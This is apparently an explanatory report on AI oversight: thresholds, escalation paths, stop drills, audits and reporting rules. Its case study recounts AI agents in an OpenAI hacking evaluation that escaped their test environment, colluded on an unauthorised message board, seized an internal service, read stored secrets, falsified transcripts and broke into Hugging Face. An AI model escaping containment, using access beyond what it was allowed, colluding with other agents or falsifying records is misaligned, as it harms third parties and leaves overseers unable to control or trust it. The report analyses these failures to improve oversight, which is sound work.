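Chandel, an engineer, wants rules written as code, and Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi designed a gateway for AI interactions. All three would go further than automatic stops and have software make most routine governance decisions, including approvals.

Some evidence suggests that this can work for single actions. OpenAI says that when software reviews Codex's actions, sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than when users approve actions themselves. The software approves around 99% of what it reviews, but as with human reviewers, a high approval rate doesn't show how carefully it checks. OpenAI says the software still catches "many" of the actions people would want to stop, which is less informative than the share Anthropic measured for its own classifier.

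Critics argue that a threshold catches only the faults someone expected. Constantin quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Nobody had applied a threshold to that model, so a threshold could not have helped.

One response is to limit outcomes instead of predicting causes. Nobody at Knight foresaw that an old function would start trading again, but a working limit on the firm's total position would have blocked the orders. A cap on hourly payouts similarly protects the shop from any fault that makes it pay far too much. OpenAI says it has also extended its monitoring to all internal uses of frontier models with tools. Neither limits nor wider monitoring helps with harm that leaves the totals unchanged. If the refund system started refusing one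 group of customers and paying another, the hourly payout could stay the same.

Thresholds also become outdated. In 1988, US exchanges set their first market-wide pause at a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones index, about 12% at the time. They later raised the threshold to 350 points. When a fall first triggered the pause, on 27 October 1997, the index had risen so much that 350 points was only about 4.5%. The exchanges switched to percentage thresholds the next year.

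Percentages solve that problem, but software that continually adjusts its own threshold can miss gradual changes. If the shop compares each week's payouts with the previous month's, a fault that adds 1% a week may never trigger a stop, although payouts would rise by 68% in a year. It is safer to give the threshold a fixed expiry date. If the committee has not renewed it after a year, the system could switch to a stricter one, which would give the owner a reason to put the renewal on the agenda.

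The objection that thresholds hide value judgements in code is harder to answer. Suppose the refund system refuses customers whose fraud score is above 80, which stops 100 fraudsters a day but also turns away 5 honest customers. Lowering the cut-off to 60 would stop 30 more fraudsters a day and turn away 35 more honest customers. A developer who changes 80 to 60 is deciding how many honest customers the shop will wrongly refuse in order to stop more fraud, even if the developer sees the change as a technical adjustment.

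The committee can keep that decision by choosing between the two outcomes and letting the developer enter the number. It should record its reasons next to the threshold. A written cut-off can be easier to question than a manager's habit of distrusting certain customers, which may never appear in any document. But some judgements don't reduce to a number. If a customer asks for a late refund because of a death in the family, the software should pass the request to a person.

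The case for letting software act at machine speed is therefore strongest when it stops or limits a system. A wrong stop usually causes some delay, and people can correct it. Letting software loosen its own limits, restart after a stop or approve a new use is much riskier, because a mistake can continue until someone notices. Control Room follows roughly this division. Software can end a job in seconds, but a job that runs an agent can't start without an approved safety case.

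### Slowing the system down

An organisation can slow the system instead of speeding up oversight. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in research jobs that could run code or reach the internet. It then reviewed those jobs one by one, at what it calls "great cost and delays" to its research. It paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider.

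Slowing a system can be much cheaper when nobody needs an immediate result. In the version of the shop example where a duty manager may stop the refund system, the response took 8 hours and 15 minutes and the fault cost £11,880. If the shop held every refund for nine hours, the manager could cancel all the wrong payments before any money left. Customers who already wait several days for a refund to reach their bank account might not notice the delay. It would also give the shop time to use slower signals, such as a sample that staff recheck each morning.

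A hold works only for decisions that cause harm only once they take effect, and only if the organisation can still cancel them. It would not help an honest customer who had wrongly been denied a refund by the system, because a delay would just make the wait longer.

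## Getting a warning to someone who can stop the work

Holding refunds for nine hours helps the shop only if a warning reaches someone who can cancel the payments within that time. Any fault that no automatic stop catches also requires a timely warning to someone who can act on it. Whether the warning arrives in time depends on how the shop designs its escalation path.

### The parts of an escalation path

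An escalation path starts with triggers, which tell staff what they must report and how urgently. A good trigger describes something an employee can see. Someone on the night shift can check whether a refund went to the wrong bank account, but may hesitate for hours over whether a fault is "serious". The refund shop could sort its triggers into three levels of severity. (The shop's figures are still invented.)

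| Severity | Trigger | Who receives the warning | Time to decide | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A customer complains about a refused refund | The system's owner | 2 working days | The complaint goes to the head of fraud |
| High | Staff find ten wrong refunds in a day | The duty manager, by phone | 1 hour | Software stops automatic refunds of £100 or more |
| Severe | A refund goes to an account that isn't the customer's | The duty manager and the head of fraud, by phone | 10 minutes | Software halts the system |

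For the two higher levels, a named person has to be on call at all hours. If a warning goes to a shared inbox, everyone can assume that a colleague is dealing with it. Six of the shop's managers could take turns, a week each. Whoever is on duty would have a work phone, the login for the control that stops the system, and written authority to use it without asking anyone else for permission.

The deadlines for all the steps must add up to no more than the longest response time the shop can allow, which was 21 minutes for the faulty update. If the monitor takes 6 minutes to detect the fault and the system takes 5 minutes to shut down, people have 10 minutes to act. The duty manager might get 3 minutes to answer the phone before the software calls a deputy, who also gets 3 minutes, leaving 4 minutes to decide. If each answers in time on 90% of calls, the chance that neither does is 1%, provided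 their absences are unrelated.

The timer on an alert should run until the manager decides whether to stop the system, even if the manager has already answered the phone. A manager can acknowledge an alert and fall asleep again, or spend the time looking for the cause, as Knight's technology team did. A manager who decides to leave the system running should write down why.

If nobody responds to a severe alert in time, the default should usually be to pause the work. Software has to carry out the pause, because the most likely reason for the lack of response is that nobody is there.

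Staff also need a way around a manager who won't act. The shop already sends severe warnings to the head of fraud, who could be allowed to stop the system without the duty manager's agreement. An employee who reports a less severe fault and hears nothing by the deadline could also call the head of fraud. The shop should promise not to punish anyone who calls in good faith, even if the alarm turns out to be false.

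An anonymous complaints channel helps when a manager habitually ignores warnings, but it is too slow for a fault that is still running. California, for example, requires large developers of frontier models to give staff such a channel for the most serious dangers, and to send monthly updates to anyone who reports one.

### Why stopping should need less authority than restarting

In the earlier examples, an unnecessary halt cost the shop £200 and a fault that ran for five hours cost £7,200. A manager who can't tell whether an alert is real should therefore stop the system whenever the chance of a real fault is above 200 ÷ 7,200, or about 3%, even if the alert is probably false. The shop can safely let a junior employee make this decision, because an unnecessary halt costs little and someone can reverse it the same morning.

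Restarting a system too early can cost more than halting it unnecessarily. Suppose the developers have made a repair and think there is an 80% chance that it worked. If it failed and they restart at once, the fault may run for another five hours. The expected loss from restarting at once is therefore £1,440, seven times the cost of an unnecessary halt. Restarting safely also requires someone to know what was wrong and whether it has been fixed, whereas anyone who can see that something is wrong knows enough to stop the system.

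The gap narrows when a halt is expensive. If stopping the refund system cost £3,600, the manager should stop it only when the chance of a real fault is at least 50%. In that case the path should include a milder option, such as restricting the system to small refunds.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, includes enough dates to trace the warnings through the company.

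The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off so that OpenAI could measure what the models could do. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without open internet access.

Around 26 May, during earlier training and testing, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, where agents on separate tasks left notes for one another. The team also saw agents reach the internet when they should not have. The agents had done this by 26 May, so the team detected it quickly. But the leaders who would handle the next incident either did not learn of the message board or did not understand its importance.

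On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to the hacking evaluation and found that its agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI doesn't give their reasoning, but an alert about hacking is easy to dismiss when it comes from a hacking test. The agents had taken administrator control of an internal service the day before, but responders didn't discover this until 5 July.

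They discovered it because the agents' activity overloaded the service on 4 July. Responders who looked into the outage the next day found an intruder's account and other signs of a takeover. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. Two groups of colleagues had already come across the message board by then, but the leaders in charge still did not understand what it meant and treated the incident as a security hole to be closed. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

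Models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

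The alert that led responders to stop the evaluation came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and was about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took control of the machine their software was running on. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, asked Hugging Face about them, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack.

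| Date | Decision or event | Step that failed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team sees the message board and the internet access | Reporting | 46 days until the breach |
| 27 June | On-call staff advise against stopping | Deciding | 14 days until the breach |
| 5–6 July | Leaders miss the significance of the message board | Reporting | 5 to 6 days until the breach |
| 7 July | Evaluations resume | Deciding to restart | 4 days until the breach |
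| 11 July | The breach begins with no monitor on the agents' reasoning | Detecting | 8 days until an alert |
| 19 July | An alert arrives | Deciding and stopping | 5 hours 34 minutes until responders begin to stop the runs |

OpenAI made the link with Hugging Face 55 days after the first warning and nine days after the breach began. It needed a better monitor in July, but people or software had already noticed the problem three times before the breach, and each time the warning failed at a later step.

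Weekends may also have contributed to the delays. 27 June was a Saturday, the outage began on Saturday 4 July, a US public holiday, and the breach began the following Saturday. The 19 July alert arrived on a Sunday, at 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. OpenAI doesn't blame weekends for the delays, and staff clearly worked through some of those weekends, but an escalation path that ran only in office hours would have missed most of these warnings.

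Shutting everything down took OpenAI longer than deciding to do so. It had shut down its known uses of the internal model's family by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the breach. It then found another version from the same family still running and shut that down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. Responders can't stop a system quickly if nobody has a list of where it runs. Control Room, which OpenAI described in November, keeps such a list for research jobs.

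An earlier stop might not have prevented the breach, because the agents found new ways out after the rebuild and might have found them whenever testing resumed. But the model behind the breach was still in training during May and June. OpenAI found that unauthorised messages between agents increased over one of the training runs that contributed to the model, and that training had rewarded some of the model's cheating. If a manager had acted on the May warning, OpenAI could have corrected these problems during training.

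OpenAI published two accounts of these signals on the same day. The technical report says that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the shorter post says they "should have".

### What outsiders found

OpenAI invited in METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which works on controlling them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

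Their account illustrates how delay can make a spreading fault harder to contain. Within a few hours of the first message on 8 July, more than 50 agents had joined the board and sent over a thousand messages. By the afternoon of 11 July, most of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. A responder who intervened on the first evening would have faced a few dozen agents instead of hundreds.

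Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A person deciding whether an alert is real would start with the transcript, so the escalation path should also include records that the agents can't change, such as network logs kept on another system.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. Their scope did not include how OpenAI handled the incident, so they provide independent evidence about what the agents did, but the account of who received the warnings and what those people decided comes from OpenAI alone.

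Fortune (2026) reported on 25 July that, according to AI safety experts, the models may have crossed into a risk category where OpenAI's own policy required a temporary pause in development. A rule like that only works if someone assesses the model in time. OpenAI determined that a different model, Astra, might have reached its Critical level for cyberattacks on 7 August, almost four weeks after the breach. A pause triggered by something staff can observe, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sealed environment, doesn't have to wait for that assessment.

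### OpenAI's new deadlines

OpenAI announced a faster escalation path on 18 August. When its monitoring system detects worrying activity, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They may end the experiment immediately, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

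The second deadline puts the burden of proof on responders who want the work to continue. On 27 June, the responders could let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have to show that the alert was false. Finding that it came from a hacking test would not be enough if the agents had also crossed a security boundary.

The rule could also have made a difference on 19 July. If the alert had counted as severe, the two deadlines together would have required a pause by about 13:03, an hour after the alert and before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

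An hour may still be too long for some faults. During the attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. If a single action of that kind could cause severe harm, a 30-minute review would come too late, and OpenAI would need an automatic stop. OpenAI says its eventual goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

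OpenAI itself has written only that its teams are "expected" to pause the activity. In August it was still working on software to end an evaluation if the people it paged did not respond. It was still developing a safeguard of this kind at the end of October, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarises a post by the company. Until that is ready, the process has a default for responders who are unsure, but none for when responders do not respond. Press reports have sometimes described the automatic safeguard as already in place. Fortune (2026) wrote that an unresolved alert would trigger an automatic pause, and that Anthropic had built a similar tool.

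Diario TI also reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging people around the clock for everything it monitors. Only alerts from frontier model training can page someone at any hour. Alerts from other work go out in office hours, and OpenAI has switched off pages for its employees' everyday use of Codex. This sensibly spares people on call from constant interruptions. But the July breach came from an evaluation, not from training, so a similar alert on a Saturday might now wait until Monday unless another security tool picked up the activity first.

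OpenAI's technical report promises four further changes to its incident response:

- Define triggers by severity, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.
- Set a standard route for warnings from both monitors and employees.
- Name the teams that must take part in a response.
- Clarify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

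What the team saw in May would have met both triggers in the first item. The last item suggests that staff weren't always sure who could make these decisions. The list doesn't include a way for staff to bypass a manager who won't act. OpenAI's committees reviewed the investigation and the repairs, which suits their pace better than responding to on-call alerts would.

### The September incident and the replay

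The new path had its first public test on 20 September, another Sunday. During a training run, a model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today. OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models for 11 days.

The automatic stop that failed in September, leaving a person to end the run two and a half hours after the alert, appears to belong to the same incident. If so, the longest delay had moved. These are all OpenAI's own figures:

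| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| From internet access to an alert | 11 and a half days | Up to 15 minutes |
| From the alert to a stop | 5 hours 34 minutes until responders began stopping runs | About two and a half hours |
| From the discovery of a fault to a restart | About 2 days (5 to 7 July) | 11 days |

Detection improved greatly, but deciding and stopping together improved by only about half and took far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI now allows for a severe alert. A faster monitor would hardly have shortened this response, but a working automatic stop could have cut more than two hours from it.

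In early July, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses its responders had found and resumed within two days, but the agents got out again within a day of the restart. In September, it had teams of AI agents attack the repaired environments before it resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that these agents escaped in previously unknown ways and that OpenAI fixed those weaknesses before restarting. OpenAI says its agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from the monitors. Testing the repairs this way is a much better basis for a restart than making repairs alone, though OpenAI carried out the tests itself.

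METR and Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring earlier in the year and found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI has also replayed the recorded July events with its current monitors on. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Responders who used their full 30 minutes would still have paused the agents more than a day before the breach. OpenAI believes the team would have had time to intervene, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

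The replay is an easier test than a new incident would be, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the July events and, in its investigation, tuned a monitor to catch the same types of behaviour. No outside body has published a check of the result.

The 30 hours in the replay are also puzzling. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents were on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face. The replay probably counts from a later escape, on 9 July. If so, it is still unclear whether the monitors would have caught the earlier escape.

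The replay also can't show what people would have done with the alert. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, responders investigated an alert and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI could test the human response by sending its on-call staff a realistic, unannounced false alert and timing how long they take to pause the work.

### Deadlines for telling the authorities

Companies also have to report some incidents externally. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for the companies that sign it.

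| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

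In California, the 15-day reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the 24-hour reports go to a suitable authority such as the police. The state defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the falsified transcripts in July qualify.

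The AI Act has separate deadlines for reporting incidents involving high-risk systems. The general limit is 15 days, with 10 days for a death and 2 days for the most widespread or disruptive incidents. These deadlines will probably matter little until the postponed duties for high-risk systems apply, from December 2027.

California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and the code's runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. Slow internal escalation therefore delays the legal deadline too. OpenAI connected its model to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so if the breach fell under the code's five-day limit, a report on 25 July, 12 days after the agents had finished, would have been on time. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection and the public a day later, much faster than either rule requires.

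Telling the people affected can take far longer than telling an authority. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

The refund shop doesn't develop frontier models, so neither set of deadlines in the table applies to it. It is more likely to face the GDPR's 72-hour limit for reporting a breach of personal data, for example if the refund system sent one customer's bank details to another. The duty manager shouldn't have to work out whether the law requires a report while trying to stop the system. The shop can have its software copy every severe alert to a named lawyer, who makes that decision and starts writing the report if one is needed.

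## Checking that oversight works and keeps working

Even if the refund shop's limits, reviewers and escalation path all work on the day the committee approves them, they can stop working without anyone noticing. Managers change jobs, phone numbers go out of date, and suppliers replace models. The committee has to keep measuring its oversight, and someone outside the committee has to check the measurements. (The shop's figures are invented, as before.)

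### Five measures

Few boards, as the NACD found, have set metrics for management's reports on AI. A committee could start with these:

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a decision | Working days from a complete request to a decision. Half of requests take no longer than the median, and nine in ten take no longer than the 90th percentile. | Requests that are still waiting don't count. |
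| Systems in the inventory | AI systems on the committee's list, as a share of all those in use | Nobody knows how many are missing from the list. |
| Requests refused or changed | Requests that reviewers refused or approved only after changes, as a share of those decided | A low figure can mean good preparation or careless review. |
| Alerts handled in time | Alerts where someone decided before the deadline whether to stop the system, as a share of all alerts | A few missed severe alerts can disappear among many lesser ones. |
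| Time to stop in a drill | Minutes from the start of a planted fault, which staff don't expect, to the system's last wrong decision | A good result in office hours may not hold at night. |

Targets can make these problems worse. If managers judge the review team by its median time, the team can improve the figure by deciding easy requests first and leaving hard ones in the queue, or by approving everything quickly. The committee should therefore always look at speed together with the share of requests refused or changed.

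### Reading a quarterly report

The shop's board receives this report:

| | Last quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 50 | 42 |
| Requests still waiting at the end | 4 | 16 |
| Median time to a decision | 6 days | 3 days |
| 90th percentile | 14 days | 24 days |
| Systems in the inventory | 35 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Requests refused or changed | 7 of 50 | 0 of 42 |
| High and severe alerts handled in time | 54 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
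| Time to stop in a drill (limit 21 minutes) | 14 minutes | 34 minutes |

A careful board member would question the three results that make the shop's quarter, apart from the drill, look good: the typical decision took half as long, the inventory is complete, and staff handled 95% of alerts in time.

The median fell while the 90th percentile rose, so the team probably decided easy requests quickly and left the hard ones. If the 16 waiting requests all take more than 24 days, about a third of all requests will have taken that long, instead of the tenth the report implies.

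The inventory appears complete only because managers counted the systems they had already registered. Suppose someone in finance searches a month of invoices and network logs and finds 20 AI systems in use, of which 15 are on the list. The inventory then covers about 75% of systems, so the shop probably has about 48 rather than the 36 listed. The true number may be higher still, because an employee who hides a tool from the committee may also keep it off the company's invoices.

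The staff's response to alerts looks worse when the board member asks about the severe ones separately. They missed the deadline on three of the four.

The refusal rate of zero needs the most explanation. If reviewers had kept to last quarter's rate of 14%, the chance of no refusals or changes in 42 decisions would be about 0.2%, so something has almost certainly changed. Owners may be preparing better requests, or software may now reject bad ones before a reviewer sees them. Owners may also be withdrawing requests after a reviewer objects informally, in which case the review is working but the figure doesn't show it. Or reviewers may have stopped looking for faults as their queue grew.

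The board member can ask how many requests owners withdrew and read the reviewers' notes on a few approvals. The head of fraud could also submit some requests with deliberate faults, such as a change whose own test results show payouts rising by 12%. If reviewers approve one, the board knows that faulty requests can get through. If reviewers catch them all, that is encouraging, but a few planted faults give only a rough idea of how many real ones reviewers miss.

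### Running a stop drill

The drill is the only one of the five measures that times the whole response, from when a fault starts to when it stops. The shop plants a harmless fault, such as refunds sent to the wrong bank accounts, using accounts it controls. Two people know about the drill and can call it off. Everyone else responds as they would to a real fault. They have to stop the system, because a drill that ends when someone gives the order to stop can't show whether the order works.

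The shop should time each part of the response separately:

| Part | Tuesday, 11 a.m. | Sunday, 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Reporting | 1 minute | 19 minutes |
| Deciding | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Stopping | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Total | 14 minutes | 34 minutes |

On Sunday the duty manager slept through the call, and the deputy's number belonged to someone who had left the company. The head of fraud eventually called back. Because nobody had made a decision within 10 minutes of the alert, the software should have begun halting the system. But a developer had set it to only send messages while running a test, and never changed it back. With the correct setting, the system would have stopped after 21 minutes, just within the limit.

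At the faulty update's rate of £24 a minute, the correction would save £312 per fault. If the shop has ten faults a year and they are equally likely at any hour, seven or eight will happen outside office hours, so the correction would save about £2,400 a year. Four drills a year, at £200 for each halt, would cost about £800.

Passing a few drills doesn't prove a team is reliable. A team that failed 40% of the time would still pass four drills in a row about one time in eight. Drills are more useful for finding particular defects, so the shop should vary them. It could hold one at night, one soon after a supplier replaces the model, and one in the week before Christmas, when the limit is only 5 minutes.

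After several drills, staff may assume that the next alert is also a drill. They should stop the system anyway, since an unnecessary halt does the shop little harm.

### What internal audit adds

The committee sets the limits, approves the systems and produces the quarterly report, so it can't independently check its own work. The internal auditors can do this because they report to the board.

Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that outside directors work part-time and rely on executives for information. The executives may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. At the shop, an auditor could recalculate the median with the waiting requests included, or search for systems missing from the inventory.

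At an AI developer, auditors could check whether the company follows its own safety framework. Pausing development is expensive, so the people who decide whether to pause have a strong reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Schuett suggests that auditors sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether compliance is only superficial. Auditors could also challenge how researchers interpret tests of their own models, and receive warnings from employees who fear retaliation.

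Schuett found no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit team. More recently, Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the 12 safety frameworks they assessed at 0% for internal audit. Both studies relied on published documents, so some companies may have auditors they haven't mentioned. Studies in other industries link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors.

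*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides internal audits into three levels. A governance audit examines who makes decisions and how warnings reach them. It costs the least and its findings stay valid longest, but it can miss practical failures. For example, Equifax, a credit agency that suffered a large data breach in 2017, had written policies for handling incidents but left known security weaknesses unrepaired.

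A system audit examines whether monitors produce useful alerts and whether staff can contain a fault under real conditions. A committee worried about response time needs this audit most, and a stop drill would fit naturally into it. A model audit examines whether the tests for a model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards against those abilities can be trusted. Its findings go out of date fastest because models and attacks change quickly.

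Auditors also need incident records, system logs and interviews with the people on call. If the shop gives them only its written escalation path, they can judge whether the path is well designed but not whether anyone follows it.

Organizations usually audit high-risk areas once a year. Major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, according to Gomez and colleagues, so about three could appear between audits. More frequent audits are rare because each one takes several weeks and takes up the time of the people being audited. Gomez and colleagues suggest adding short reviews, lasting 6 to 8 weeks, after serious incidents, and automated checks where controls change quickly. Someone also has to check that the software running the automated checks works.

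An audit team can lose its independence if senior managers influence it informally, and few people know both auditing and AI. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. This gives the company expertise it lacks without sending its most sensitive information outside. Former members of a safety team can be good auditors, but they should wait before auditing controls they helped to design.

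### External checks on AI developers

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The governor signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement to companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and whose revenue, including that of affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), but the annual audits start a year later.

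The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on safety frameworks and transparency. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the responsibility and authority to carry out the rules. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants the work again next year has a reason to be lenient. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

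The Act requires a framework to describe how the developer responds to critical safety incidents, but it doesn't set a maximum time for stopping a model. Because developers must also comply with their own frameworks, an auditor could hold a company to any deadline in its framework. A company that promised to pause a dangerous model within 30 minutes could fail its audit if it took two hours, while one that promised to act "promptly" might pass after the same delay. The Act may therefore discourage developers from publishing exact deadlines.

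Illinois requires developers to report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. These deadlines appear in a separate section that the annual audit doesn't have to cover.

California regulates the auditors instead. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may conduct "covered" audits. Auditors may not take or seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would have protected their independence better by also barring them from joining the company for 12 months afterwards.

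The register may have little use at first. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires frontier developers to have independent audits. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, an earlier draft of the law defined a covered audit as one that state law requires. If the final law kept that definition, it won't apply to audits that companies choose to have. A second California law, SB 813, creates a voluntary framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and takes effect on 1 January, according to Senator McNerney's office. MLex (2026) expects these laws to prepare the way for later audit requirements.

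On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. A promise to hire an auditor also leaves open what the auditor will test.

Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside experts work inside it as embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An embedded evaluator could watch staff respond to a real incident, which an annual auditor would probably miss. But what the evaluator sees depends on what the company lets them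 examine. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face breach, their scope left out how OpenAI had handled it.

| Check | Binding? | Who has to comply | Does it test speed of response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Only against deadlines in the developer's own framework |
| California AB 1405 | Yes, from 2029 | Auditors who conduct covered audits | No, it sets rules for auditors |
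| California SB 813 | No, joining is voluntary | Organisations that choose to take part | Depends on the assessment |
| White House accord | No | The six companies that signed | Depends on what the auditor agrees to test |
| Embedded evaluators | No, these are public pledges | Anthropic and OpenAI | Possible if the evaluator may examine incidents |

None of these checks covers the refund shop. If it hires an outside auditor, it can write an unannounced night drill into the contract.

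### When an approval should lapse

An approval should lapse when the tests it relied on no longer apply to the system. In a post for the Oxford Business Blog, Erpenbach suggests that boards periodically ask whether a system still does the same job and influences the same decisions as when they approved it.

A fixed expiry date on a system's approval helps to catch gradual changes that no single event would prompt anyone to review. For example, employees may come to rely on a tool's recommendations until it effectively makes the decisions. A high-risk system might need renewal every year and a low-risk one every three years.

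A model update needs a faster check, since the new model may behave differently immediately. Suppliers release updates too often for a full review each time, so the shop could treat an update like a pre-approved change, provided the new model passes the usual tests on past requests. This requires the supplier to announce updates and keep the old model available for a while. The shop could also send the same few hundred test requests every day to detect unannounced changes.

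A change of supplier should end the approval. The new supplier may store customers' data elsewhere, offer different monitoring or take longer to stop a request, and testing the model's answers would not reveal these differences.

Renewals add to the review queue. If the shop's 36 listed systems all needed a yearly review, the team would receive three more cases a month. It already gets 18 and can handle 20, so its backlog would grow by one case every month. If only the six riskiest systems needed a full yearly review, the average time per case would rise from 15 days to 20. Owners could renew the other 30 by rerunning the tests, and internal audit could recheck a sample.

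### The case against more audit

People who oppose more auditing argue that it takes staff away from safety work and produces documents nobody uses. A&O Shearman warns companies against becoming paralysed by "impractical, resource-heavy governance". Audits can also delay decisions. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, and Schuett, who supports internal audit, thinks auditors might have found faults that would have added weeks or months. He also warns of "assurance fatigue", in which a board receives so many uncoordinated reports that it struggles to use them.

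Another objection is legal. Cooley points out that regulators can use an audit report to find a company's weaknesses, and that the report can become evidence in a lawsuit. Managers who fear this may write less down, which would leave the next auditor with less to examine.

Schuett replies that a delay can be in the developer's own interest. He cites Alphabet, which lost $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. A rushed release can be expensive, but an auditor of risk management might not have caught those mistakes.

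Many audits don't have to hold up a release. According to Gomez and colleagues, model audits cause the most delay because a launch often has to wait for the result. Audits of monitoring and incident response can usually happen while developers keep working, and software can collect much of the evidence. Schuett recommends that auditors combine their reports where they can, which would give the board less to read.

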